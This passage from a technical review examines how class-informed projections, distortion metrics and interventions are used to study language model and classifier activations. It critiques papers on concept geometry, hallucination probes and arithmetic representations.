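| The same cosine, separate 70% samples (prediction: 0) | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence that the concept vectors are real. It combines a held-out projection with a shuffled baseline, and random words also scored near 0 on the real concept vectors. But the lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so a random split can put "dog" in the training set and "dogs" in the held-out set, which makes the test easier.

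The second row supports the critics, because meaningless lists pass this test as well as real ones. Park and colleagues attribute this to the shared words. Most of that effect is gone in the third row. The calculation with orthogonal words gives −0.24 when the child has half as many words as the parent, nearly the same as their shuffled baseline. Real concepts stay near 0 because their words have much in common, so a 70% sample gives almost the same vector as the full list.

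That makes the third row weaker evidence for a special hierarchical geometry than it seems. If the children divide up the parent's words, the parent's mean is a weighted average of the children's means. The dot product between the parent's mean and the difference between a child's mean and the parent's then averages to zero over the children, whatever the words mean. It could still be far from zero for individual children, so the fact that it is close to zero for most of them is of some interest. The right angles also depend on the whitening, and disappeared when Park and colleagues only centred the vectors.

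The paper's intervention experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because made-up categories of orthogonal words would give the same pattern. Adding the vector for "animal" minus "plant" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average, and changed the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words by only −0.06. In the last layer, these changes are just products of the concept vector with word vectors, and the researchers estimated the concept vectors from all the words.

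The critics' emotion plot showed joy words near zero on the sadness axis, but the critics had not estimated a vector for joy. The reply estimated one from their word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between sadness and joy, and 0.68 between sadness and sadness minus joy, which is far from a right angle. The critics reported that Park and colleagues also rejected the idea that sadness and joy should point in opposite directions, since some contexts make both kinds of word more likely.

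A reader of the earlier critique wondered whether ChatGPT's nonsense words were random enough, so they drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. These tokens also formed simplices, but smaller ones than the animals did. The size of a simplex may therefore provide information that its existence does not.

On balance, the critique is right about the simplex plots and about orthogonality measured on all the words, but it doesn't account for the held-out words. Even a real hierarchy in the vectors could come simply from which words tend to appear together in text, as *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) argues.

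### Language families

In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied the same whitening to eight languages in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the vectors of words and their translations to get a direction, such as English to French.

They tested these directions on held-out data by projecting each word pair onto a direction estimated from the other pairs. Most translations scored clearly higher than random word differences, whose scores centred on zero. The effect was weaker for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish.

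Most directions that had no language in common were nearly orthogonal. Marinov and colleagues acknowledge that whitening in high dimensions can produce near-orthogonality on its own, so they focus on the exceptions, which tended to involve related languages. Studying the exceptions is a better use of the method, because random labels would not favour related languages.

Their claim about language families has less support. The four Germanic languages formed a tetrahedron roughly at right angles to a direction for the whole family, and the Romance languages looked similar. The researchers report no tests of these plots with shuffled vectors, random categories or held-out words. If the word vectors were orthogonal, randomly dividing a list into four equal "languages" would also produce a regular tetrahedron at right angles to the list's mean.

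Similar languages also lay closer together within the tetrahedron, which a random division would not produce. But some words are spelled the same in several languages, such as "hand" in English, Dutch and Swedish. If such a token is on two lists, it pulls their means together even when its vector is random. Shuffling the vectors but not the word lists would show how much of the closeness comes from shared words.

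## Measuring distortion and choosing the trade-off

Held-out points and shuffled labels show how much of the separation in a plot comes from the labels, but not how far the plot departs from the activation vectors. An analyst needs to know both before choosing a trade-off parameter. A plot can change which points are neighbours, the separation between classes or the overall layout, and no single score measures all three.

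### Trustworthiness and continuity

For n points and a neighbourhood size k, trustworthiness is

T(k) = 1 − (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ (rank of j among i's neighbours in the data − k), where j runs over the false neighbours of i

The nearest neighbour has rank 1, so a false neighbour from just outside the true neighbourhood adds a penalty of 1, and a more distant one adds more. Continuity has the same form, but j runs over the missed neighbours and the ranks come from the plot. For k below n/2, Z is nk(2n − 3k − 1)/2, the largest total the penalties can reach, so both scores lie between 0 and 1.

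Take five points on a line, and a plot that moves only A:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position in the data | 0 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 16 |
| Position in the plot | 19 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 16 |

With k = 1, B and C remain each other's nearest neighbour, and so do D and E. A's nearest neighbour changes from B in the data to E in the plot. E is A's fourth nearest neighbour in the data, so the penalty is 4 − 1 = 3. Z is 5 × (10 − 3 − 1)/2 = 15, and the trustworthiness is 1 − 3/15 = 0.8. Continuity is also 0.8, because B is A's fourth nearest neighbour in the plot.

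The score is 0.8 even though A's neighbours are as wrong as they could be. When k is small compared with n, even a random arrangement of the points scores about 0.5 on average, so most of the useful range lies above that. The scores also depend on k. Colange and colleagues computed them for every k from 2 to half the number of points, which is safer than choosing one value.

### Class-aware versions

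Colange and colleagues also introduced two scores that count only the errors most harmful to the classes. Between-class trustworthiness counts a false neighbour only if it belongs to another class, and within-class continuity counts a missed neighbour only if it belongs to the same class. Both use the same Z as the ordinary scores, so neither can be lower than its ordinary version.

Suppose A, B and C are cats, and D and E are dogs. The plot has moved A away from the other cats and placed it near the dogs, and both class-aware scores are 0.8. Now suppose A is a dog that lies near the cats in the data. The plot has moved it to the other dogs, and both scores rise to 1, although the positions are the same as before. These scores are therefore perfect for a plot that hides an exception by moving it into its own class.

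The Isolet results show the same weakness. Every supervised method except NCA did about as well as ClassNeRV on the class-aware scores, even supervised UMAP and supervised Isomap, which removed nearly all the overlap between similar letters. These scores help show whether a plot mixes or splits classes, but they can't detect over-separation.

### Comparing class separation before and after

In *Classes are not Clusters*, Jeon and colleagues measure how well each pair of classes separates in the original space and again in the plot. Let s_data and s_plot be these two measurements for one pair, each between 0 and 1. Averaging over all pairs gives

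label-trustworthiness = 1 − average of max(0, s_data − s_plot)

label-continuity = 1 − average of max(0, s_plot − s_data)

Label-trustworthiness falls when the plot loses separation, and label-continuity falls when the plot exaggerates it. Here is a made-up example with three classes:

| Pair | In the data | In the plot | Loss | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and dog | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 |
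| Cat and truck | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Dog and truck | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 |

Label-trustworthiness is 0.95 and label-continuity is 0.80. The full table of pairs is more informative than these averages, especially when there are many classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so a plot could fully separate two completely mixed classes and lose only 0.02 of its label-continuity.

The separation measure must give comparable values in hundreds of dimensions and in two. Jeon and colleagues require that it stay the same when all distances double, or when they all grow by the same amount, as tends to happen in high dimensions. The silhouette score does not meet the second condition. Distance consistency, which depends on how many points lie closer to the other class's mean than to their own, meets both. So does a version of the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread around the class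 means with the distances between those means.

The researchers tested the scores in six experiments. In three, they kept the data fixed and damaged the plot, for example by sliding six separate discs on top of one another. In the other three, they kept the plot fixed and damaged the data, so that the plot showed more separation than the data had.

| Score | Plot loses separation | Plot exaggerates separation |
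| --- | --- | --- |
| Label-trustworthiness | Falls | Steady |
| Label-continuity | Steady or slightly up | Falls |
| Trustworthiness and continuity | Both fall | Both fall |
| Silhouette of the plot alone | Mostly falls | Steady |

The silhouette of the plot stayed steady in the last three experiments because the plot never changed. Ordinary trustworthiness and continuity reflected the distortion but not its direction. The class-aware scores gave mixed results. Within-class continuity rose in one experiment, where six balls in 100 dimensions gradually merged while the plot still showed six separate discs.

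Label-continuity depends on the separation measure. With distance consistency, it didn't fall in that experiment until the balls almost coincided, because distance consistency measures overlap rather than the width of a gap. The Calinski–Harabasz version fell earlier, so it is the better choice for a class-informed plot, where false gaps are the main worry.

Jeon and colleagues then ran t-SNE on 94 labelled datasets with perplexities (the effective number of neighbours) from 1 to 1,024. t-SNE exaggerated class separation at intermediate perplexities and understated it at low and high ones, as measured by the Calinski–Harabasz version. Distance consistency changed much less. In Fashion-MNIST, for example, pullovers, coats and shirts overlap in the original space, with pairwise scores of only 0.37 to 0.45, and in every plot the researchers inspected. The gap between trousers and dresses varied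 with the perplexity. Overlap in a t-SNE plot is therefore better evidence about the original space than the width of a gap.

These experiments tested only methods that don't use labels, and Jeon and colleagues left class-informed methods for future work. They also suggest building the scores into the objective of such methods. That might produce better plots, but a method that optimises one score needs to be checked with another, independent score.

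### Rank correlation of distances

Neighbour scores with a small k say little about whether the plot puts whole classes in the right places. A simple check on the global layout is to rank all pairs of points by distance, once in the data and once in the plot, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. With m pairs and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the plot keeps the order of all distances, and a value near 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

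The five points make ten pairs. Moving A leaves six distances and their ranks unchanged, but the ranks of the other four shift by 7, 5, 5 and 7 places. The squares of these shifts add up to 148, so ρ = 1 − 888/990, or about 0.10. The same plot had a trustworthiness of 0.8. One misplaced point matters much less in a large dataset, but a misplaced class can have a similar effect.

To judge only how a plot arranges the classes, the analyst can apply the formula to the distances between class means. If ten classes are nearly equidistant, however, the order of the 45 distances is mostly noise, so a low correlation doesn't mean the plot is bad. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between classes. If points in different classes are already always further apart than points in the same class, moving the classes further apart keeps all the ranks, and ρ stays at 1.

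### Finding out why a cluster is missing

When a plot doesn't show the expected clusters, the data may not contain them, or the method may have lost them. In *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich distinguish these cases by examining the links between data points that t-SNE and UMAP use to produce a layout. If the clusters are missing from the links, the layout can't recover them.

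For each point, the researchers compute

precision = weight of links to its own class / weight of all its links

recall = L / (L + M)

For each point, L is the number of own-class points linked to it, and M is the number missing. A strict count of M includes every own-class point without a direct link. A lenient count includes only those that the point can't reach through a chain of own-class links. A parameter α mixes the two counts, from lenient at 0 to strict at 1.

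Their first example has three well-separated clusters of 50 points. At a perplexity of 2, precision is perfect but recall is very low, and t-SNE breaks each cluster into fragments. Lenient recall reaches 1 at a perplexity of 5, and strict recall reaches 1 at 68. Above 68, some links connect different clusters, and precision falls to 0.92 at 80 and 0.37 at 149. Computing these scores requires only the links, so an analyst can test many perplexities without drawing a plot for each.

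A harder case is a dataset of 19,029 nerve fibres from the brain, grouped into eight bundles. At t-SNE's usual perplexity of 30, the bundles broke into pieces. A search for the perplexity with the best F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) found 606, which scored 0.95 under the lenient count. One bundle still had low recall and needed a perplexity of 1,331 when considered alone. Requiring denser links inside that bundle raised the perplexity to 4,609, but three other bundles then moved close together in the plot. Much of the fragmentation came from the default setting, but no single perplexity suited all eight bundles.

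The method can also show that the layout step caused a distortion. In one UMAP plot of the fibres, one bundle appeared to cut another in two. Recall for the divided bundle was very high, so the links still connected its two parts, and another run with the same settings drew it in one piece. The second plot had a higher silhouette score, but the score alone couldn't show which plot matched the links.

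Searching for the perplexity with the best F-score uses the labels, so the resulting plot is mildly class-informed even if t-SNE never receives them. Any permutation test therefore has to include the search. With supervised UMAP, the analyst should compute precision before the label step, which weakens the links between classes. A point with half its link weight in its own class has a precision of 0.5 before this step and about 0.99 after it at the default target_weight.

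### Sweeping the trade-off parameter

These scores make it possible to choose a trade-off parameter on better grounds than how clean the plot looks. The procedure is the same for any method:

1. Split the points into a fitting set and a held-out set, and choose the scores and values of k in advance.
2. Measure class separation for the held-out points in the original space, for example by the accuracy of nearest-neighbour predictions from the fitting set.
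3. Fit the projection at settings from no labels to full supervision, with several random starts if the method uses them. Add settings wherever the plot changes quickly.
4. At each setting, project the held-out points without their labels. Compute trustworthiness, continuity and the distance correlation among them, and measure class separation in the plot the same way as in step 2.
5. Draw one graph with class separation on the horizontal axis and the structure scores on the vertical axis. Mark the separation from step 2 with a vertical line.
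6. Prefer a setting near the line that still has high structure scores. If two settings are about equal, take the one with less supervision.
7. Publish the plots for several settings, including one without labels, together with the graph.

The table shows a made-up sweep for a layer in which the original vectors give an accuracy of 84% on held-out points:

| Label weight | Trustworthiness, held-out | Continuity, held-out | Accuracy, held-out (%) | Accuracy, fitted points (%) |
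| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 72 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 79 | 83 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 83 | 90 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 84 | 97 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 84 | 100 |

A weight of 0.5 is a good choice here. Raising it to 0.75 adds one point of held-out accuracy but preserves much less structure. Accuracy on the fitted points climbs to 100% as the weight increases, so choosing the weight by that measure alone would probably lead to the worst plot in the table.

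The line is a reference rather than a strict limit, because nearest neighbours in the original space give every unit equal weight. Irrelevant units can hide a real difference that a projection then finds, as SIR did in the simulated data with 500 features. Held-out accuracy above the line can reflect such a difference, but the plot still makes the classes look more separate than they are by distance in the layer. When accuracy on fitted points is above the line, the more likely explanation is that the method moved the points according to their labels, as in the supervised Isomap plot of Isolet.

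Methods such as ClassNeRV compute positions only for the points they are fitted to, so step 4 requires an extra rule for placing new points. Without one, the analyst can still draw the graph for the fitted points and add a second curve from shuffled labels.

Colange and colleagues published a sweep of this kind for ClassNeRV on the Globe data, varying the balance t and the supervision level e. Raising t lowered trustworthiness and raised continuity. Raising e improved both class-aware scores and the accuracy of nearest-neighbour predictions. They scored the same points they used to fit the maps, so the sweep shows what each parameter does but not how much of the class separation would carry over to new points.

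### Groups computed in the full space

Even at the best setting, a flat picture has some distortion. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) avoids this distortion when finding which points form groups by working in the full activation space. It links every pair of points closer than a threshold and counts each connected set as a group. As the threshold rises from zero, single points join into small groups, which merge until only one remains. A group that lasts over a wide range of thresholds is unlikely to be noise.

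In the table of eight photographs, a threshold of 1.5 recovers the three clusters, which last until the threshold reaches about 8.9. Two scores compare the groups with the classes:

purity = (1/n) × sum over groups of the size of the largest class in the group

homogeneity = (1/n) × sum over classes of the size of the largest part of the class in one group

Purity and homogeneity are both 6/8 = 0.75 here. Purity is below 1 because dogs and foxes share a group, and homogeneity is below 1 because the cats are split between two groups.

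Athreya and Rosen used cosine distance to compare how a vision transformer, an image classifier built like a language model, represents 200 test images from CIFAR-10. Homogeneity was about 0.05 in the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 in layer 10 and 0.87 in layer 11, the last. The number of groups dropped from about 199 to 33 as the classes came together. After Athreya and Rosen filtered out the small groups, layer 11 had nine or ten left in each of ten repeats with different samples, close to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

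Storing the network's weights with less precision, as companies do to make models cheaper to run, reduced accuracy only from 96% to 94%. But homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 in layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 in layer 11. So homogeneity can reveal changes inside a network that barely affect its accuracy.

The method still uses labels in one step, when it selects the threshold that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity. This choice can hide coarse structure. Leaving all 200 images separate scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.72. If a layer divided the images perfectly into two groups, six classes of animal and four of vehicle, that division would score 0.44 because each group mixes several classes. The method would then select the threshold that leaves all 200 images separate. The early layers' low homogeneity therefore shows that they lack groups matching the ten classes, but they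 may still have coarser groups.

Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that single-linkage clustering, a much older method, would find the same groups. Single linkage merges two groups if a chain of closely spaced points connects them, so a few ambiguous images could join two classes. The program also draws the groups on a PCA plot. The plot doesn't affect the grouping, but the outlines of groups that are separate in the full space can overlap on it.

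### Many linear views in motion

The Grand Tour, which Daniel Asimov introduced in 1985, shows the data as an animation instead of a single picture. It smoothly rotates the points in the full space and projects them onto the screen, eventually coming close to every possible linear view. Each frame is an orthogonal projection, like a PCA plot, so two groups that are separate in any frame are also separate in the data.

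Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020), in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, applied it to small image classifiers, mainly to the final layer, which gives a probability for each of ten classes. In a linear view of this layer, an input with probabilities p_c appears at

Σ_c p_c h_c

where h_c is the screen position of an input that certainly belongs to class c. An image that the network finds equally likely to be a sandal or a sneaker therefore lies exactly halfway between the two corners. The viewer can also drag the corners to set up a particular view.

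In one such view of Fashion-MNIST, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most of the uncertain images along its edges, so the network was usually uncertain between only two kinds of shoe. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the interior of their triangle, which indicates confusion among all three. t-SNE wrongly separated the three kinds of shoe. UMAP isolated them as a group, but its plots didn't show whether the network was confusing two classes or three.

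Linear views are also easier to compare over time, because the projection can stay fixed while the network trains. The MNIST classifier learned to recognise the digit 1 only at epoch 14 and the digit 7 at epoch 21 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). A fixed linear view showed the points for those digits moving to their corners, but the change was hard to spot in t-SNE and UMAP plots because all the points moved between epochs.

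The researchers positioned the triangles' corners by hand, knowing the classes, so this projection is class-informed too. Images from the other seven classes can land in the same place. The moving tour helps tell them apart by showing the same points from other angles.

Touring works less well for wide layers. Suppose two classes are ten within-class standard deviations apart in a layer of 768 units, with the same spread in every direction. In a random two-dimensional view, the gap shrinks to about half a standard deviation, and the classes overlap almost completely. A viewer could wait a long time for a frame that separates them. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger suggest first reducing the layer to a moderate number of dimensions with a nonlinear method and then touring the result. This makes the gap easier to find, but the reduction can introduce distortions that rotation will not reveal.

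## Class-informed projections of language model activations

Researchers have tested most class-informed methods on pixels, sounds or simulated data. When they use labels to project a language model's activations, they usually want to know whether the model represents a concept in a particular way and whether its output depends on that representation, not just whether the classes look separate.

### Word pairs in Gemma-2-2B

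If a model represents "capital of" as one direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. If a, b, c and d are the vectors for Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, they form a trapezoid when b − a is proportional to d − c, and a parallelogram when the two differences are equal. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looked for such shapes in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google.

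They first searched the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's own activations for word pairs from an earlier dataset, where each pair illustrates a relation such as country and capital. The four points from two such pairs were also usually far from forming a trapezoid.

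Word length was part of the cause. In layer 0, the first principal component of the difference vectors mostly tracked the difference in length between the two words' last tokens. As a made-up example, suppose one axis represents the capital relation, with a step of 2 for every pair, and another represents word length in letters. The step from Austria to Vienna is then (2, −1), and the step from Switzerland to Bern is (2, −7). These steps are 47° apart, but removing the length axis makes both (2, 0).

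Li and colleagues removed such distractors with LDA, treating each difference vector as a point and each relation as a class. LDA discounts directions that vary a lot within a relation, so it can suppress distractors like word length without anyone having to identify them first. This is useful because some of them had no obvious meaning.

After LDA, the differences formed tighter clusters, one per relation, and the shapes came closer to trapezoids and parallelograms. Li and colleagues call the improvement dramatic but don't quantify it. They plot the silhouette score against the number of LDA dimensions and conclude from it that relations are easier to separate in middle layers such as layer 12.

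They report no tests with shuffled relation labels or held-out pairs, and no interventions, for this result. The first two matter a great deal here because Gemma-2-2B's vectors have 2,304 dimensions, so with 20 relations and 50 pairs for each, there would be fewer points than dimensions. LDA could then produce perfect parallelograms even from nonsense pairs, much as Golechha and colleagues obtained simplices from random words.

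A more convincing test would leave out one relation completely. Word length varies within every relation, so the within-class scatter of the others should be enough to identify it as noise. If removing that noise made the unseen country–capital pairs parallel, overfitting couldn't be the reason. A simpler test would subtract the effect of word length by regression, which doesn't need relation labels.

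The same study has better controls for another claim, that autoencoder directions that are active together also lie close together. Li and colleagues took about 16,000 directions from layer 12 and grouped them by how often they were active in the same blocks of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents. One group was active mainly on code and mathematics. A classifier trained on 80% of the directions predicted the groups of the rest from their positions, with accuracy 74 standard deviations above the result for random directions.

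Chance is thus a very unlikely explanation, but random directions are a weak baseline. An autoencoder direction tends to become active when the activation vector points in roughly the same direction, so two similar directions will often be active on the same text whether or not the model organises its concepts into regions.

### Truthful and hallucinated answers

Labels can affect a plot even if the projection never receives them, because the analyst can use them to choose which layer to plot. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) is an example. It studies three chat models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) on four datasets of up to 400 items each, about half with truthful answers and half with false ones. The models did not write these answers. Aiersilan ran each question and answer through the model and kept each layer's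 vector at the answer's last token.

A linear classifier trained on a single layer separated the two kinds of answer well. At the best layer, its AUROC on held-out items was between 0.904 and 1.000, depending on the model and dataset. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random truthful answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Aiersilan then drew PCA and t-SNE plots for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, using for each the layer with the widest gap between the class means relative to the spread within the classes. In six cases this was block 0, the embedding layer. The truthful and false answers overlapped heavily in those plots, and Aiersilan attributes the gap between the means to word identity.

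The models' architecture supports this explanation. In the embedding layer, the model has not yet combined the last token with the rest of the text, so the vector there depends only on which token it is. Any difference between the classes must come from the words or punctuation marks that end the answers. Suppose 60% of truthful answers and 40% of false ones end in a full stop, and all the others end in the same word. Both classes then occupy the same two positions in the plot, but their means differ by a fifth of the distance between those positions.

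The plots are more informative at the layers where the classifier did best. On TruthfulQA, the two kinds of answer formed visible groups at block 14 of Llama and block 19 of Qwen. These groups are better evidence than they would be in a supervised plot.

It is less certain that the groups reflect truthfulness. The best AUROC on HaluEval-QA was 0.997 or higher for every model, but a language model wrote the false answers in that dataset, so the classifier may partly detect a writing style. A classifier trained only on the text of the answers would show how much of the result depends on the chat models.

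Overlap between the training and test data could also explain the near-perfect score on the fourth, synthetic dataset. Its source lists contain 78 facts, which would make only 156 items with one true and one false item for each. The set of 400 must therefore contain repeats or close variants, and some of these probably ended up in both the training and test data.

Aiersilan didn't test whether a classifier trained on one dataset works on another, and calls this an important next step. If it does, writing style or repeated items would be less plausible explanations. The study also included no interventions, so it doesn't show whether the models use the difference.

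### Structure in the inputs and structure the model uses

Even a separation that passes every test with shuffled labels and held-out data may reflect a difference between the inputs that the model does not use. Suppose the next layer of the network in the photograph example takes input only from unit 2. Day cats and night cats would still be far apart along unit 1, so LDA would find this gap, and it would appear in new photographs too. But setting unit 1 to the same value for every photograph would not change the network's output.

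The gap therefore shows that daytime and night-time photographs differ and that this layer still contains the difference, but not that the network uses it. Much of the input's structure can survive a layer's transformation without having any function. In an extreme case, Rauber and colleagues' untrained network kept digits largely separate.

To find out what the network uses, researchers change the activations and observe the output. Let the columns of P be perpendicular unit vectors that span the projected subspace, and let h be an activation vector. The two usual interventions are:

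- ablation: h → h − PPᵀ(h − h̄), where h̄ is the mean activation
- patching: h → h + PPᵀ(h′ − h), where h′ is the activation for another input

Ablating a subspace removes the differences between inputs within it, and patching replaces one input's values there with another's. In the photograph example, ablating unit 1 sets it to 5.5 for every photograph and does not change the output. Ablating unit 2 sets it to 5 for every photograph, and the network can no longer distinguish cats from dogs.

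### Testing class-mean projections on arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) did a much more thorough study, *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, of how GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B represent two-digit addition and multiplication. They recorded activations in five layers of each model at the "=" sign just before the answer, and kept only the problems that the model solved. They ran four tests, the last of which used interventions.

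They used 108 quantities, which they call concepts, as labels. Examples are the first operand, a carry, and the last digit of the answer. Each combination of model, layer, and concept is one cell, for a total of 3 × 5 × 108 = 1,620 cells. They repeated the analysis after removing the direction of the answer token, and again after rescaling every vector to length 1. The later tests pool all three versions.

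The projection in the first test is PCA on the class means. Kumar and colleagues refit it 1,000 times with shuffled labels. Starting with the leading direction, they kept each direction in turn until the class means no longer varied more along it than in 99% of the refits. A cell counts as decodable if they kept at least one direction.

By this standard, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. Another 155 cells were untestable because fewer than two values of the concept had the required 30 problems. Among the 1,465 testable cells, 99% were decodable and 20 failed.

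"Decodable" is a weak claim here, partly because the labels were shuffled across individual problems. Many problems share an operand, and their activations are probably similar. Suppose the value of the first operand accounts for a fifth of the variance in 10,000 addition problems. If an analyst divides its 100 values at random into two groups of 50, the variance between the two class means is about 20 times what shuffling individual problems produces, so a meaningless concept like this would often count as decodable.

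The subspaces of different concepts also overlap. Kumar and colleagues found that 78% to 91% of pairs, depending on the model and task, were closer to each other than random subspaces are. A plot coloured by one concept can therefore show the structure of another.

### How well the distances survive

The projected subspaces have a median of nine dimensions. To check whether the projection preserved distances, Kumar and colleagues ranked all pairs of problems by distance before and after the projection. The median Spearman correlation between the two rankings was about 0.99985.

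This result is impressive, but distances can keep their order while their ratios change greatly, as with the impostor blood cells. The projection drops the part of each squared distance that lies outside the subspace. If that part is roughly the same for every pair, groups can look much further apart, relative to their size, than they are. Comparing the average squared distance inside the subspace with the average in the full space would show how much the projection discards.

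The subspace also leaves out real structure. In the addition cells, the strongest direction outside it had, on average, six to eight times the variance expected from noise.

The result also does not apply to a two-dimensional plot, since nine dimensions can preserve much more than two. In the example that Kumar and colleagues plot in detail, the three coordinates with the most variance account for 72% of the variance between the class means.

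### Which concept a shape belongs to

The second test is meant to identify the shape the classes form inside the subspace. Kumar and colleagues fitted six shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, and compared each with a smooth curve that has no repeating pattern. The six also include a ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the number, and a torus, which combines two circles with different periods. They scored each shape by how probable it makes the data, averaged over all the ways of orienting and stretching the shape, so that a complicated shape gets no advantage from unnecessary flexibility.

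The ribbon scored highest in 1,208 of the 1,457 cells where shapes were fitted, and the torus in 230. These were also the only winners in the 338 comparisons with strong support. A ribbon makes sense for two-digit numbers, because the last digit repeats every ten steps while the number itself keeps growing. But the method compares only the shapes on its list, so another curve might fit better.

The third test checks whether the shape could come from a related concept. In 23 × 17 = 391, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21. Answers end in 1 when the product of the last digits is 1, 21 or 81, so the class mean for "ends in 1" is a weighted average of the class means for those three products. The digit's class means therefore lie in the span of the products' class means. Removing the subspace of the products also removes the digit's shape, apart from any directions that the first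 test dropped.

Kumar and colleagues listed related concepts in advance for 46 of the 108 concepts, removed the related concepts' subspaces, and refitted the shapes. They call a concept's shape "owned" if its lead over the smooth curve grows after the removal, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 cells with a verdict, 253 (19%) were owned. Resampling the concepts gave a range of 13% to 25%.

This rule is strict enough that a shape that keeps nearly all of its lead still counts as inherited, so the 81% of shapes in that group are not all by-products of other concepts. The results for some concepts also follow largely from the arithmetic. Answer digits and carries owned none of their 217 shapes, and several of these quantities, like the last digit, are fixed by a single concept on the list. Leaving a related concept off the list can bias the result the other way by making a shape look owned.

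An owned shape, such as that of the sum of the two tens digits in layer 20 of GPT-J, is more surprising. Removing the combined subspace of the two digits took away 70% of the variance, but the ribbon's lead over the smooth curve almost doubled. If the model only stored the digits separately and added their vectors, the class means of the sum would lie in that subspace, and removing it would have erased the shape. The model therefore seems to represent the sum in a way that the separate digits don't explain.

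### Whether the answers depend on the shape

In the fourth test, Kumar and colleagues ablated each concept's whole subspace, and then only the directions its shape occupies (at most five). Over the 1,330 cells, ablating the whole subspace lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points and ablating only the shape's directions lowered it by 7.7, so the shape accounts for about 61% of the effect.

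The averages hide large differences between layers. For six main addition concepts, the changes in accuracy were as follows (whole subspace / shape only, in percentage points):

| Model | Layer 4 | Middle layer | Deepest layer tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J | −1.9 / −1.2 | −53.0 / −39.0 | −12.2 / −4.8 |
| Llama | 0.0 / 0.0 | −28.3 / −12.8 | −15.3 / −0.2 |
| Pythia | −0.5 / −0.5 | −47.3 / −16.0 | −29.5 / −9.3 |

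In the deepest layer tested in Llama, ablating the whole subspace lowered performance by 15.3 points, but ablating the shape had almost no effect. A plot of the shape in that layer would show a pattern that hardly affects the answer.

The near-zero effects in layer 4 are harder to interpret. Later layers can still get information from the operand positions, so removing it at the "=" sign this early may not hurt performance even if the model uses the same information elsewhere.

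Kumar and colleagues call a cell causally active if ablating the shape changes the correct answer's logit (the model's raw score for a token) by at least 0.5 more than ablating random subspaces of the same size does. About 41% of owned shapes and 42% of inherited ones were causally active, so knowing whether a concept owns its shape is little help in predicting whether the output depends on that shape.

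Only 46 of the 1,330 cells (3.5%) passed all four tests. Some of these are the same concept and layer with different preprocessing, so there are 26 distinct cases, five of which passed with all three kinds of preprocessing. One of the 46 is the tens-digit sum in GPT-J. Ablating its shape reduced accuracy by 35.5 points, while ablating its whole subspace reduced it by 56.6.

The strict thresholds keep the count low, so it is not an estimate of how many concepts the models use. It also covers only one position in the text and three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. Still, a high rate of decodability would have poorly predicted the results of the other tests.

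### What an intervention can miss

A large effect from ablation doesn't establish that the model uses the labelled concept. The subspaces in the arithmetic study overlap so much that removing one concept usually removes part of another.

The random subspaces are also a lenient comparison. A random five-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains about 0.1% of the variance on average, while a subspace built from class means can contain far more. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they matched the number of dimensions but not the variance. Ablating an unrelated concept with similar variance would be a stricter test.

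Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, describe another problem with patching a subspace. It can activate a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, but no later layer uses it. The second affects the output, but is always 0 on ordinary inputs.

We now patch along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, from an input at (−1, 0) into one at (1, 0). The difference between them is (−2, 0), and its part along the diagonal is (−1, −1), so the patched vector is (0, −1). The second unit changes from 0 to −1, which changes the output. The network never uses the class difference along this direction on a real input, but the patch makes it look as though it does. In this example, patching each unit separately would reveal the mistake.

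The direction that best separates two classes can be the wrong one to move an activation along. Suppose an activation vector is p·(1, 0) + q·(1, 1), where p measures tense and q measures formality. An analyst can read tense without interference from formality by projecting onto (1, −1), which is at right angles to (1, 1). But adding (1, −1) to the vector changes formality as well as tense, because it raises p by 2 and lowers q by 1. To change only tense, the analyst can add (1, 0) instead.

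LDA tends to find the first kind of direction, while the difference between the class means is closer to the second, as long as the classes don't also differ in formality. An analyst who finds a separation with LDA can therefore plot the activations along the LDA axis and intervene along the difference between the class means.
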